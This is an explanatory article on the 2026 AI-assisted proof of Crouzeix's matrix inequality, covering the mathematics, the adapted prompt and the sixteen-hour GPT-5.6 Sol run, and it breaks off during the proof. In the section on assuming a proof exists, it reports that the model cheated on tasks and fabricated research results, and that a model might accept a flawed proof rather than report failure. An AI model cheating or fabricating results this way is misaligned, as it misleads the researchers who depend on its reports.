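# Shanmu Jin's sixteen-hour GPT-5.6 Sol session on Crouzeix's conjecture

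## The conjecture, the doctor and the model

Crouzeix's conjecture is an inequality about matrices that the French mathematician Michel Crouzeix proposed in 2004. It limits how large the result can be when a matrix is put into a polynomial, and for 22 years nobody could prove it in general. On 27 July 2026 Shanmu Jin (金山木, Jin Shanmu in Chinese order), a neurosurgery resident in Beijing, posted a proof. OpenAI's language model GPT-5.6 Sol supplied the missing step. Jin had given the model a long prompt, and it worked for about sixteen hours without another human message. Crouzeix and several other specialists have since checked the proof and accept it.

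### The inequality

A square matrix A is a table of complex numbers with n rows and n columns. It turns a vector x (a list of n numbers) into another vector, Ax. The operator norm of A, written ‖A‖, is the largest factor by which A stretches any vector.

One can also put a matrix into a polynomial. If p(z) = z² + 3z + 1, then p(A) is the matrix A² + 3A + I, where A² means A applied twice and I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. The conjecture is about how large ‖p(A)‖ can be. Since p is easy to compute at complex numbers, one would like to bound ‖p(A)‖ using the values of p(z) on some suitable part of the complex plane.

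The first candidate is the set of eigenvalues, the numbers λ for which some nonzero vector x satisfies Ax = λx. If A is normal, meaning that it has a full set of mutually perpendicular eigenvectors, as real symmetric matrices do, then ‖p(A)‖ is exactly the largest |p(λ)|. For other matrices the eigenvalues are a much poorer guide. *Crouzeix's Conjecture*, a set of 2009 seminar slides by the numerical analyst Anne Greenbaum, explains that they still determine long-run behavior, such as whether the powers A, A², A³ and so on shrink to zero. They do not determine how the powers behave before then. For example, the 2×2 matrix with 100 in the upper right corner and zeros elsewhere has only 0 as an eigenvalue, and its square is the zero matrix, yet it sends the vector (0, 1) to (100, 0), which is a hundred times as long.

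Crouzeix worked with a larger set, the numerical range W(A). It consists of all the numbers x∗Ax, where x is a vector of length 1 and x∗ is x written as a row with each entry replaced by its complex conjugate. The numerical range is a closed, bounded region of the plane, and it is convex by a classical theorem of Toeplitz and Hausdorff. It contains every eigenvalue λ, because x∗Ax = λ when x is an eigenvector of length 1 for λ. For a normal matrix it is the smallest convex region containing the eigenvalues, and for other matrices it usually extends further.

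The conjecture is that for every square complex matrix A and every polynomial p,

‖p(A)‖ ≤ 2 · max |p(z)|, the maximum running over all z in W(A).

The same 2 has to serve for matrices of every size and polynomials of every degree.

A closed, bounded set K that contains the eigenvalues of A is called a C-spectral set for A if ‖r(A)‖ is at most C times the largest value of |r| on K, for every rational function r (a ratio of two polynomials) without poles on K. John von Neumann proved in 1951 that the disk of radius ‖A‖ around the origin is always a 1-spectral set. The numerical range fits inside that disk and is often far smaller, so Crouzeix's inequality uses a tighter region but needs a factor of 2. In the preprint *The Numerical Range Is a 2-Spectral Set* (2026), Jin proves the inequality for polynomials and, more generally, for any function that is holomorphic (differentiable in the complex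 sense) on a neighbourhood of W(A). The result in the title follows because a rational function with no poles on W(A) is holomorphic near it.

The constant 2 in the conjecture cannot be any smaller, as a 2×2 matrix shows. Let J be the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (0, 0), and let p(z) = z, so that p(J) = J. J sends (a, b) to (b, 0), which is never longer than (a, b), and it leaves the length of (0, 1) unchanged, so ‖J‖ = 1. To find the numerical range, take a unit vector x = (a, b). Then x∗Jx = āb, where ā is the conjugate of a. The product |a||b| takes every value from 0 to 1/2, reaching 1/2 when |a| = |b|, and changing the phases of a and b gives āb any direction. W(J) is therefore the whole disk of radius 1/2 around 0. The largest value of |p(z)| on this disk is 1/2, and ‖p(J)‖ = 1, so the ratio is exactly 2. Weisstein gives this standard example in *Crouzeix's Conjecture*, an entry in the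 online encyclopedia MathWorld.

For p(z) = z the upper bound is also easy to prove. Any matrix splits as A = H + iK, where H and K are Hermitian (each equals its own conjugate transpose). The numbers x∗Hx and x∗Kx are then the real and imaginary parts of x∗Ax. The norm of a Hermitian matrix is the largest absolute value in its numerical range, so neither ‖H‖ nor ‖K‖ exceeds the largest |z| in W(A), and ‖A‖ is at most twice that. For other polynomials, the same argument shows that ‖p(A)‖ is at most twice the largest absolute value in the numerical range of p(A). This is not enough, because the conjecture requires a bound of twice the largest |p(z)| on W(A), and the numerical range of p(A) can extend beyond that largest |p(z)| by as much as a quarter, according to a corollary that Jin draws in the preprint.

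### What the bound is for

Numerical analysts want the inequality because it turns a question about matrices into one about ordinary functions. Software that computes a function of a matrix, say the exponential that solves a system of linear differential equations, in practice computes s(A) for some simpler polynomial or rational function s. Apply the inequality to the difference f − s and it bounds the error: ‖f(A) − s(A)‖ is at most twice the largest |f(z) − s(z)| on W(A). GMRES, a widely used iterative method for large linear systems Ax = b, fits the same mould. After k steps the residual b − Ax is at least as small as any polynomial p of degree k with p(0) = 1 could make it by acting on the starting residual. Suppose W(A) lies in the disk with centre 3 and radius 1. The polynomial (1 − z/3)ᵏ is at most 1/3ᵏ in size there, so after ten steps the residual is at most 2/3¹⁰ of what it was,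 about 0.003 per cent. (With the best constant known before 2026, about 2.414, the same guarantee arrives a fraction of one step later. Practitioners gain little speed from the sharper number; what they gain is the knowledge that it is the right one.)

### From 11.08 to 2.414

Crouzeix proved the inequality for 2×2 matrices in the 2004 paper that posed the general question. For larger matrices the first problem was to find any single constant that would do for all sizes at once. In 2007 Crouzeix found one, 11.08. Ten years later Crouzeix and César Palencia, of the University of Valladolid in Spain, brought it down to 1 + √2, or about 2.414, and there the general bound stayed until 2026. (Their method controls the matrix only in combination with an unwanted companion term, and the information it uses about the pair allows nothing better than 1 + √2.)

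Jin summarises the intervening partial results in the introduction to *The Numerical Range Is a 2-Spectral Set*. Several groups had proved the constant 2 for particular families of matrices, including perturbed Jordan blocks, some weighted shift matrices, and 3×3 tridiagonal matrices whose numerical range is an ellipse centred at an eigenvalue. Malman, Mashreghi, O'Loughlin and Ransford had shown that for each fixed matrix size some constant strictly below 1 + √2 works. Those constants could still approach 1 + √2 as the matrices grow, so the result did not improve the bound for all sizes together.

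There was also numerical evidence. In *Numerical Investigation of Crouzeix’s Conjecture*, Greenbaum and Overton (2016) rearranged the inequality and studied what they call the Crouzeix ratio, the largest |p(z)| on W(A) divided by ‖p(A)‖. If the conjecture is true, this ratio is never below 0.5. They computed it with Chebfun, a software package for accurate computation with functions, and used an optimisation method called BFGS to minimise it over matrices and polynomials together. A single pair with a ratio below 0.5 would have refuted the conjecture. It is now known that no such pair exists, but in 2016 this kind of search was the most direct test available.

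Anyone who took up the problem in 2026 therefore had a precise target, a general theorem that missed it by about 0.41, and a sizeable literature on what the existing tools could and could not do.

### Shanmu Jin

Jin is a neurosurgery resident and postdoctoral researcher at Peking Union Medical College Hospital. After a first degree in geology at Peking University, Jin earned a doctorate in medicine. Jin's formal training in mathematics ended with the basic courses that science undergraduates take, and the rest was self-taught. The fullest press account is China Newsweek's 2026 article *协和医院医生，攻克22年数学难题* (roughly, "Union Hospital doctor cracks a 22-year-old mathematical problem"), carried by the web portal NetEase (网易).

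Jin was researching transcranial ultrasound, which is ultrasound sent through the skull, and that work led to matrix analysis. While reading about the subject, Jin came across Crouzeix's conjecture and liked it, partly for its short statement and partly because it connects the algebra of matrices to shapes in the plane.

Jin turned down repeated interview requests from China Newsweek, and most of what the press knows comes from Jin's correspondence with two mathematicians: Alex Townsend, an associate professor at Cornell University, and Greenbaum, now an emeritus professor at the University of Washington. The two wrote an article about the proof for SIAM News, the newspaper of the Society for Industrial and Applied Mathematics. Townsend told China Newsweek that when he first read the preprint, he assumed its author had systematic training in advanced mathematics.

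On 11 February 2026, more than five months before the proof, Jin posted a preprint on numerical ranges, *Degeneracy of the Operator-Valued Poisson Kernel Near the Numerical Range Boundary* (2026). The phrase "no formal training in advanced mathematics", which Yicai Global (2026) used in its English news flash, is accurate, but it can leave the impression that Jin typed in a famous problem more or less at random, which does not fit this earlier work.

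The construction usually called the double-layer potential assigns a matrix to each point σ of a smooth convex curve around W(A). To get this matrix, one inverts σI − A, rotates the result according to the curve's outward direction at σ, and keeps the Hermitian part. As long as W(A) lies strictly inside the curve, the matrix is positive definite, which is the matrix counterpart of being a positive number. Since a 1999 paper by Delyon and Delyon, mathematicians have used these matrices as weights along the curve to turn the values of a function f there into information about f(A).

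In February, Jin asked what happens to the weight as the curve tightens onto W(A). Where the curve approaches a boundary point that is not an eigenvalue of A, the smallest eigenvalue of the weight falls to zero, and Jin computed how fast, under a condition that keeps the relevant eigenvalues apart. Where an eigenvalue of A sits on the boundary, the weight splits into three parts: one grows without bound, one shrinks to zero and one stays of ordinary size. This explains why computer calculations that integrate around a tight curve become unstable. Numerical experiments in the preprint agreed with the predicted rates.

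None of that was an attempt to prove the constant 2. But the July proof uses the same positive weight, which Crouzeix and Palencia had also used. So by February Jin was already working with the central tool of the field, a better starting point than the geology degree suggests.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and ChatGPT Work

GPT-5.6 came in three versions, Sol, Terra and Luna. In its preview post, OpenAI called Sol its strongest model yet and introduced a "max" setting that gives it the most time to reason before it answers. According to the trade publication Techzine, developers paid 5 dollars per million input tokens and 30 dollars per million output tokens for Sol (a token is a word or a piece of one), twice the price of Terra and five times that of Luna. In ChatGPT, Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise subscribers could use Sol, while free users got Terra. After a limited preview, OpenAI opened GPT-5.6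 to the public on 9 July 2026.

ChatGPT Work came out the same day. In an ordinary chat, the model answers a message and then does nothing until the user writes again, while Work mode is meant for longer tasks. OpenAI's launch post, *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026), describes an agent that breaks a goal into smaller steps and can work on a project for hours, completing the steps on its own. The technology comes from Codex, OpenAI's agent for programmers. The post gives month-end budgets, campaign briefs and preparation for sales meetings as examples, but no open problems in mathematics.

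Jin ran GPT-5.6 Sol in this mode, according to *What Does the AI Proof of Crouzeix’s Conjecture Mean for Research Mathematics?*, a commentary from the mathematics department at Washington University in St. Louis that draws on Townsend and Greenbaum's article. The session therefore used a commercial product, whereas AI companies have announced other results from internal models that outsiders could not try. Newer versions have since followed. OpenAI's Arabic release notes, *ملاحظات الإصدار* (2026), record the arrival of GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October and also mention a GPT-6.1 Sol.

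### The dates

The session took place in July 2026, weeks before the press reported it. It must have ended by 27 July, when Jin posted the first version of the proof on Preprints.org, a server that publishes papers before peer review.

The earliest possible date is almost as certain. GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work became generally available on 9 July. Jin adapted the prompt from one that OpenAI had written for the cycle double cover conjecture, which concerns loops in networks. Howlett (2026), in *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, published in Scientific American on Tuesday 14 July, dates OpenAI's proof to the previous Friday, 10 July, and mentions that OpenAI also released the prompt. That leaves about two and a half weeks for Jin to adapt the prompt, run the model, write up the result and post it.

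Word of the proof spread in August. Townsend had been asking ChatGPT to prove the conjecture on and off for a year, and had received arguments that either contained errors or got stuck at a crucial step. When he tried again on 30 July, ChatGPT searched the web and returned a link to Jin's preprint, with the comment that it had found no mistake. (The technology outlet Xinzhiyuan, in 网易's *困扰数学圈22年的难题，居然被协和实习医生解决了？* (2026), gives 30 July as the date of the proof, but that is when Townsend found it.) Specialists were discussing the result at an operator theory conference in Quebec City in the first days of August, and Jin posted a revised version of the paper on 7 August.

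The general press followed a week later. Xinzhiyuan published its piece on 13 August, and Yicai Global's flash and a South China Morning Post report appeared on the 14th. 凤凰网's *中国医生用GPT-5.6破解22年数学难题，Crouzeix本人确认正确* (2026) summarised the South China Morning Post report in Chinese. Xinzhiyuan and the South China Morning Post both drew on Townsend and Greenbaum's article. Weisstein dates that article to 15 August, so an earlier copy must have been circulating by the 13th.

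## The prompt and the sixteen-hour run

Jin adapted the prompt that OpenAI had published with GPT-5.6 Sol's proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem from the 1970s. Jin replaced that conjecture with Crouzeix's, tightened the rules on looking things up, and kept most of the rest.

### OpenAI's prompt for the cycle double cover conjecture

In this branch of mathematics, a graph is a set of points with lines, called edges, between some of them. A cycle is a loop along the edges that returns to its start without visiting any other point twice. The conjecture is that one can pick a collection of cycles so that every edge lies on exactly two of them. On a cube, the borders of the six faces do this, because two faces meet at every edge. A triangle has only one cycle, which is counted twice.

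The exception is a graph with a bridge, an edge that is the only link between two parts of the graph. A loop that crossed a bridge could return only by crossing it again, so the conjecture leaves such graphs out. If one can draw a graph on paper without lines crossing, the regions between the lines serve as faces and the argument for the cube carries over. The difficulty lies in the other graphs. OpenAI's *A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture* credits Tutte, Itai and Rodeh, Szekeres, and Seymour with posing the problem.

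OpenAI used a setting called Ultra, in which Sol hands out parts of the work to other copies of itself, usually called agents. Each agent works on its own piece of the task and reports to a root agent, which coordinates the others. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*, the run took just under an hour, with 64 agents working in parallel. The mathematician Thomas Bloom praised the proof but complained that it lacked citations.

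OpenAI's *Prompt Used for "A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture"* is less than two pages long. It opens with exact definitions and the statement to prove, then lists results that would not count, such as proofs for special kinds of graph, computer checks up to a fixed size, and reductions to another unproved conjecture. The rest is mostly rules for managing the search. The root agent starts its agents on very different approaches and keeps a register of "approach families", grouped by underlying idea rather than wording. If too many agents drift into one family, it moves some of them elsewhere. If an approach stalls on a missing step about as hard as the conjecture itself, the root agent marks it as blocked and reopens it only when there is a new idea. Other agents try to refute every candidate proof. When a whole round fails, the root agent starts another.

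Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Howlett that most of this is "scaffolding" to make the model put in the effort the problem needs. A Hacker News commenter, mNovak, had the same reaction, and found it odd that OpenAI still had to use so many words to tell its newest model to actually solve the problem. Another reader in the thread guessed that the model needs these instructions because a broad, slow search is a bad idea for most questions, so a model that searched that way by default would be worse at its ordinary work.

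OpenAI's prompt told the model to "spend at least 8 hours" before even considering giving up, which Howlett singles out as perhaps the most important instruction of all. Yet the run took less than one hour. The model may have ignored the number or added up the hours of all 64 agents, or the minimum may have applied only to giving up, leaving a model with a finished proof free to stop. In any case, the eight-hour minimum did not keep the model going, and if the line helped, it helped as encouragement.

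### What Jin kept and what Jin changed

Jin put the adapted prompt in a public GitHub repository. According to 凤凰网, the repository also holds the final paper, earlier drafts, a version of the proof in Lean (a programming language that lets a computer check every step) and a report on the axioms that version relies on. China Newsweek reports on 网易 that it also includes a record of the ChatGPT conversation, from which Jin had removed private information.

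Brett Wick, who wrote the commentary published by Washington University in St. Louis, gives the most detailed description of the prompt. The prompt he describes closely follows OpenAI's text. Both include the approach families, the hostile checking, the rule about equally hard lemmas, the demand for concrete results and the new rounds after failure. They also share one sentence word for word, which tells the model to assume that a proof exists.

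The clearest change is that Jin restricted outside information more tightly. OpenAI let its model search the web for general background and standard theorems, but not for a solution or to find out whether the conjecture was still open. According to China Newsweek, Jin's task description barred the model from using the web at all, and from using past conversations, other projects or local files.

Jin also had to replace the list of errors to look for. OpenAI had told its checking agents to watch for loops that use an edge twice, bridges that appear halfway through an argument, and other mistakes that only make sense for graphs. Wick describes the checks in Jin's version in general terms: gaps, circular reasoning, unjustified assumptions, and false intermediate claims.

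Jin ran the prompt in ChatGPT Work, while OpenAI had used Ultra with up to 64 agents at once. The number of agents in Jin's run is unknown. It is also unclear from the published descriptions whether Jin kept the line about eight hours.

### The instructions one by one

The web ban kept the model from reading 22 years of papers that called the problem open and described methods that fell short. A model that reads those papers first is likely to give up early or repeat their methods. In mid-July there was no published proof to copy. Once there was one, a ban would also have kept a model from finding it, as ChatGPT did in Townsend's last attempt, when it found Jin's preprint online.

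The ban on local files and old conversations was useful because Jin had been working on numerical ranges since at least February. With access to Jin's notes, the model might have reused their assumptions along with their ideas, and it would have been harder to tell afterwards where the decisive idea came from.

Some press reports overstated this rule. Both 凤凰网 and Xinzhiyuan's article on 网易 say the model was "physically" cut off from the network. That cannot be literally true, since Jin reached GPT-5.6 Sol over the internet, and China Newsweek traces the restriction to the text of the task description. The restriction was therefore at least partly an instruction not to look online, and nobody has reported whether Jin also switched off the search tool. Xinzhiyuan is also wrong that the rule forced the model to reason from axioms, since the model had learned a great deal of mathematics in training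 and the proof makes heavy use of a tool from 1999.

The instruction to pursue several approach families at once addresses a tendency Wick describes, in which a language model seizes on the first plausible idea and keeps elaborating it long after it has stopped being useful. Crouzeix's conjecture can be treated, for example, as a problem about convex regions, about putting matrices into functions, or about dilations, where one studies a matrix as the corner of a larger and better-behaved one. In OpenAI's version of the rule, the root agent also doesn't tell most of the agents in the early rounds which approach is currently the favourite, so that they don't all crowd into it. The agents share ideas only later, when each approach has gone far enough for its weaknesses to show.

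A related rule stops one attractive idea from taking over the whole search. In this field, the obvious candidate was the argument Crouzeix and Palencia used to reach 2.414 in 2017. Ryan O'Loughlin, a mathematician at the University of Reading who has worked on the conjecture since 2021, told China Newsweek that many researchers had tried since 2017 to get a smaller number out of that argument. Any agent that knew the literature would have been inclined to try the same. The proof does build on the 2017 work, and O'Loughlin compares the advance to turning the knobs on the same machine. So the rule did not steer the model away from the obvious candidate, and at most it kept other routes open.

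Another rule concerns equally hard lemmas. A lemma is a smaller statement proved on the way to a larger one, and a common mistake is to "reduce" a conjecture to a lemma that only restates it. This is easy to do with Crouzeix's conjecture. Every matrix is a limit of matrices whose eigenvalues are all different, so proving the inequality for those matrices proves it for all of them. Such matrices are much easier to handle, but the remaining statement is exactly as strong as the original, and an agent that stopped there would have achieved nothing. Jin uses the same reduction in *The Numerical Range Is a 2-Spectral Set*, but adds a new argument for matrices with distinct eigenvalues. OpenAI's wording allows for this, since it counts a route that ends in an equivalent lemma only if the route also supplies a new proof of that lemma.

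Agents also had to return lemmas, equations, constructions or counterexamples. A message that an approach looked promising did not count. This rule suits problems about matrices, because a small example is often enough to disprove a false lemma.

The easy argument for p(z) = z, for instance, would prove the whole conjecture if the numerical range of p(A) never reached further from 0 than the largest |p(z)| on W(A). A 2×2 example shows that it can. Let A have 2 in the upper right corner and zeros elsewhere, so that its numerical range is the disk of radius 1 around 0, and let p(z) = z² + 2z − 2. Since A² is the zero matrix, p(A) = 2A − 2I. Its numerical range is the disk of radius 2 around −2, which reaches as far as −4, but |p(z)| never exceeds the square root of 13.5, about 3.67, on W(A). An agent that returns this calculation saves the others from trying the same approach, whereas reporting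 encouraging progress on it would only waste their time.

Adversarial checking means that some agents have the job of breaking candidate proofs. The failure here is familiar from ordinary use of these models. Each step of an argument sounds reasonable, and the model that wrote it concludes that the whole is sound. A matrix proof can go wrong very quietly. For example, it might begin by writing A in terms of its eigenvectors, which works for most matrices but fails for the 2×2 matrix J that shows the constant 2 to be the best possible, because J does not have enough eigenvectors. Such a proof could be correct in every later line and still miss the case that matters most. (The repair is the limit argument above, but somebody has to notice that a repair is necessary.)

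One commenter in the Hacker News thread suspected that OpenAI's specific list of errors came from earlier false proofs by the model. Another asked whether OpenAI had released anything about those proofs. Xinzhiyuan mentions a further rule in Jin's prompt, that an approach is ruled out only when another agent has found a counterexample to it. OpenAI's text has no such rule. If Jin added it, it would fit with the rule about hard lemmas, because a stalled approach would be set aside and ruled out permanently only if an agent found a counterexample.

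The last two instructions require the model to start a new round when the current one fails and to continue until it has a complete proof that survives the checks. Without them, the easiest thing for a model to do after an unsuccessful hour is to write a summary of why the problem is hard. OpenAI explicitly ruled out such summaries, along with partial results and "best effort" answers. For Crouzeix's conjecture, the same standard would exclude a proof for all 3×3 matrices or a general bound of 2.3, though specialists would have been glad to have either.

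### Assuming that a proof exists

Jin copied this sentence from OpenAI unchanged: "assume for purposes of this task that a complete affirmative proof exists". When Jin gave the model that instruction, nobody knew whether such a proof existed.

The assumption is meant to stop the model from replying that the problem is open. Without it, a model that recognises a famous conjecture can declare it open, describe what others have done, and stop. Howlett reports that many mathematicians have seen models do this. One Hacker News reader described models that refused to attempt the P versus NP question, a famous problem in computer science, because it was too hard.

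The assumption that a proof exists affects how hard the model tries, but it must not be used as a step in the proof. "A proof exists, therefore the conjecture is true" is a valid inference but worthless as a proof. A checker has to catch this circularity in less obvious forms too, such as when an agent accepts a doubtful lemma because the conjecture would need it to be true.

Wick calls this the dangerous part of the prompt. A conjecture may be false, or it may be true but far beyond the model's ability to prove. Wick argues that if a complete proof is the only permitted ending, a persistent enough system may eventually accept a proof with a subtle gap rather than report failure.

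There is some evidence that GPT-5.6 would be open to that temptation. In safety documentation quoted by R&D World, OpenAI acknowledges "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results". The evaluation organisation METR, which tested Sol before its release, detected so much cheating that it could not give a figure for the model's abilities on its software tasks. Those tasks were not attempts at mathematical proofs, so the evidence is indirect. The faulty proofs of this same conjecture that ChatGPT had given Townsend are more relevant, and some of them looked complete until he checked them. The adversarial agents are a limited defence against such errors, because they are copies of the same model and may well miss the same mistakes.

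Jin's proof is correct, so the damage did not occur in this case. More generally, outside readers can catch a gap in a proof, since the whole proof is on the page. Townsend and Greenbaum write at the end of their SIAM News article, *The Neurosurgery Resident Who Proved Crouzeix's Conjecture*, that they expect more results like this from people outside the profession, with experts still doing most of the verification. The blogger Jason Kottke reproduces the passage. If a prompt makes false proofs more likely, those experts will have more to check.

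Outside checking helps much less with the other half of Wick's objection. If the conjecture is false, a model that obeys the prompt can't finish with a correct proof, so it either runs until somebody stops it or produces a proof with a mistake. A referee can find the mistake, but the hours are gone, and the failure of one proof gives no reason to think the conjecture more or less likely.

This is a real possibility, as OpenAI's own work shows. In May 2026, as 凤凰网 mentions, the company announced that an internal model had solved Paul Erdős's 1946 planar unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among a given number of points can be exactly one unit apart. A Hacker News commenter pointed out that the result was a counterexample, not a proof. A model told to assume that an affirmative proof existed would have spent its time trying to prove a false statement.

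The bet was a good one for Crouzeix's conjecture, since earlier partial proofs and computer searches all suggested it was true. If the bet had failed, Jin would have lost sixteen hours' use of a commercial service. The same sentence is harder to defend in a prompt for a conjecture that specialists doubt, or for a search that runs for weeks.

Wick would accept three outcomes: a proof, a counterexample, or a precisely described obstruction. The description of an obstruction would have to rigorously identify the exact barrier that stops several independent approaches, so a report that the model got stuck would not count.

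Allowing counterexamples seems right, and for this conjecture it would have added little work. A counterexample would have been one matrix and one polynomial, and anyone with a laptop could have checked it by computing two numbers. Looking for one does take agents away from the search for a proof, but the agents who test lemmas on small matrices are already doing much of the same work. It would be absurd if one of them found a counterexample to the conjecture and wasn't allowed to report it.

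The third outcome is more doubtful. Thomas Ransford and Felix Schwenninger showed by example in 2018 that the abstract estimate behind the Crouzeix–Palencia argument cannot give anything better than 1 + √2. That is a precise and rigorous description of a barrier, so if Jin had told the model that a barrier was an acceptable answer, it could have rediscovered this one in the first hour and stopped, missing a proof close to the blocked approach. Wick's requirement that several independent approaches must fail would help. Still, a model that cannot be trusted to recognise a gap in its own proof is not obviously better at telling a true barrier from the point where it ran out of ideas. A referee would also find it harder to confirm that no known approach gets past some point than to check a proof line by line.

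A reasonable compromise would be to allow a counterexample at any time and an obstruction only after a long minimum effort. OpenAI seems to have been undecided about this. In one line of its prompt, it tells the root agent to report the strongest result it has established and the exact gap that remains if no proof survives, which is close to what Wick wants. A few lines later, OpenAI forbids partial results and isolated missing lemmas, and permits the model to return only with a complete proof. These instructions conflict, but the model found a proof, so it didn't have to choose between them.

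### The sixteen hours

According to Townsend and Greenbaum, who heard it from Jin, Jin started the run, sent no further messages, and after about sixteen hours had the argument, including the sampling step on which the proof depends. Townsend told China Newsweek that Jin had said the run that finally produced the proof lasted sixteen hours, but that he himself did not know the details of what happened during it. Yicai Global, Xinzhiyuan and others give the same figure but add no independent evidence for it. In the preprint, Jin states which idea came from ChatGPT and mentions help with exposition, bibliography and typesetting, but gives no running time.

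There is no particular reason to doubt the sixteen-hour figure, since ChatGPT Work is meant for long runs and Jin has published more about the session than most people in that position would. Under the stopping rule, the run was to end when the model had a proof that had passed its own checks, so the run's length depended on the search rather than on a time limit set by Jin.

The sixteen-hour figure also measures clock time, not work. OpenAI's run on the cycle double cover conjecture lasted just under an hour with 64 agents, or at most 64 agent-hours. Jin's run would total 16 agent-hours if one agent worked throughout, 64 if an average of four did, and 1,024 if 64 did. It may therefore have used less computing than OpenAI's run or many times more. It is impossible to tell which without the number of agents, and nobody has published a figure for the computing or its cost.

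Townsend refers to the run that "finally" produced the proof, which could mean that earlier runs failed. The two and a half weeks between OpenAI's prompt and Jin's preprint could in principle fit about 25 consecutive sixteen-hour runs, although Jin could not have spent all of that time on runs. The published accounts neither mention a failed attempt nor rule one out. If there were several, the proof took more than sixteen hours of total running time, and the prompt is less reliable than one success in one attempt would suggest.

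On 13 August, Xinzhiyuan wrote that the model had gone through tens of thousands of rounds of forming a hypothesis, overturning it and rebuilding. This is the most widely repeated figure after the run's sixteen-hour length, but it is much less well supported. 凤凰网 repeated it a day later in almost the same words, in its summary of the South China Morning Post's report, and neither outlet names a source. The figure does not appear in Wick's commentary or in China Newsweek's later and more careful article, although both draw on Townsend and Greenbaum.

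Producing 20,000 hypotheses in sixteen hours would mean a new one about every three seconds, or one about every three minutes from each of 64 agents. A large team of agents could do that if every small guess in the middle of a calculation counts as a hypothesis. If the word means a serious idea for a proof, as most readers will assume, the figure is hard to believe. Xinzhiyuan does not define the word, and its article is not a good sole source for a statistic. It places Townsend at the University of Washington, though he works at Cornell, and says he had been putting the conjecture to GPT-5.6 for a year, though the model had been on general release for three weeks.

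Xinzhiyuan also describes Jin pressing the enter key and leaving for work. As a neurosurgery resident, Jin may well have had to do so, but the only documented fact is that Jin did not intervene.

The public accounts contain almost no detail about what happened during the run. Neither the specialists nor the journalists who have written about it describe which families of approaches the agents tried, how many candidate proofs the checking agents rejected, or what the model was working on when it found the sampling step. The model may have found that step in the second hour and spent the rest of the time on checks and dead ends, or it may have found it in the fifteenth.

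## The proof and the step the model supplied

The proof starts from the positive weight that Delyon and Delyon introduced in 1999. This weight gives a bound on f(A) plus a second, unwanted matrix, and for two decades the difficulty was to get from there to a bound on f(A) alone. The sampling step, which GPT-5.6 Sol found during the session, makes the second matrix cancel.

### Why the older method stopped at 1 + √2

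Draw a smooth convex curve around W(A). Let f be a function that is holomorphic on and inside the curve, scaled so that |f| ≤ 1 there. The goal is then to show that ‖f(A)‖ ≤ 2. Cauchy's integral formula recovers f(A) from the values of f on the curve:

f(A) = (1/2π) ∫ f(σ) ν(σ) (σI − A)⁻¹ ds.

Here ν(σ) is the outward direction at the point σ, written as a complex number of length 1, and ds is a short piece of the curve. If the matrices ν(σ)(σI − A)⁻¹ were positive, f(A) would be a kind of weighted average of the values of f, and it could not be large. In general they are not even Hermitian. Adding the conjugate transpose repairs this, and the result is the weight

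D(σ) = (1/2π) [ν(σ)(σI − A)⁻¹ + its conjugate transpose].

Let Z = σI − A. Then 2πD(σ) = Z⁻¹ (νZ∗ + ν̄Z) (Z⁻¹)∗, so D(σ) is positive if the middle factor is. For a unit vector x, x∗(νZ∗ + ν̄Z)x is twice the distance from the point x∗Ax to the tangent line at σ. That point belongs to W(A), which lies on the inner side of every tangent line because the curve is convex, so the middle factor is positive.

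If A is a 1×1 matrix with entry a, the weight of a piece of the curve is the angle it spans as seen from a, divided by π. The angles around a add up to 2π, so the total weight is 2. For larger matrices the total is 2I, because Cauchy's formula for the constant function 1 gives I and the conjugate transpose of that integral gives another I.

The repair has a cost. Integrating f against D gives f(A) plus an extra term:

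∫ f(σ) D(σ) ds = f(A) + g(A)∗.

Applying Cauchy's formula to the conjugates of the values of f gives g, the companion of f. Since |f| ≤ 1 and the total weight is 2I, the norm of f(A) + g(A)∗ is at most 2. Schwenninger and de Vries point out in *The double-layer potential for spectral constants revisited* (2024) that 2 is the best bound for this combination when the curve is convex. The function f = 1 attains this bound because it is its own companion, which makes the sum 2I.

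So a bound with the right constant had been available since 1999, but it applied to a sum that includes g(A)∗, not to the matrix in the conjecture. Bounding the sum does not by itself bound the term without g(A)∗, because two large matrices can have a small sum.

Crouzeix and Palencia got to 2.414 by using one more fact: when the curve is convex, the companion also satisfies |g| ≤ 1. Ransford and Schwenninger (2017), in *Remarks on the Crouzeix–Palencia proof*, cut the rest of the argument down to a few lines. Let K be the largest value of ‖f(A)‖ over all f with |f| ≤ 1, and write F for f(A) and N for g(A). Multiplying out shows that

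F F∗ F F∗ = F (F + N∗)∗ F F∗ − (F N F) F∗.

The left side has norm ‖F‖⁴. The first term on the right has norm at most 2K³, because F + N∗ has norm at most 2. In the second term, FNF is the matrix that comes from the function f·g·f, which is also at most 1 in size, so FNF has norm at most K and the whole term has norm at most K². When ‖F‖ takes its largest possible value, K, this gives K⁴ ≤ 2K³ + K². Dividing by K² gives K² ≤ 2K + 1, so K ≤ 1 + √2.

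The example with which Ransford and Schwenninger ruled out anything better from this estimate uses the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 0), whose eigenvalues are 1 and 0. The region consists of two small separate disks around those eigenvalues. Let h be the function equal to −1 on the disk around 0 and +1 on the disk around 1. Then h(A) has rows (1, 2) and (0, −1), and its norm is exactly 1 + √2. If −h plays the part of the companion, h(A) − h(A)∗ has rows (0, 2) and (−2, 0), with norm 2. Both facts that the 2017 argument uses are therefore true in this example, and the norm is still 1 + √2. (It does not contradict the conjecture, because W(A) contains the whole segment from 0 to 1 and the two disks do not.)

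Ransford and Schwenninger noticed that the artificial rule for choosing companions in their example sends the constant function 1 to −1, whereas the true companion of 1 is 1. They asked whether also requiring the rule to send 1 to 1 would bring the constant down to 2. Jin's proof uses this requirement at the origin sample below, and a corollary in *The Numerical Range Is a 2-Spectral Set* shows that the answer is yes for diagonalisable matrices, those with a full set of eigenvectors.

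Others kept working with norms and got a little further. In *Double-layer potentials, configuration constants and applications to numerical ranges*, Malman, Mashreghi and colleagues (2024) replaced 1 + √2 with 1 + √(1 + a), where a depends on the shape of the region. This gives a better constant for every fixed shape. But they also constructed thin quadrilaterals for which the bound approaches 1 + √2, so it doesn't give a better single constant for all shapes.

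### All the powers of f at once

Jin first works with a matrix B that has n distinct eigenvalues and whose numerical range lies inside the curve. The aim is to show that ‖T‖ ≤ 2, where T = f(B). A limit at the end extends the result to every matrix A.

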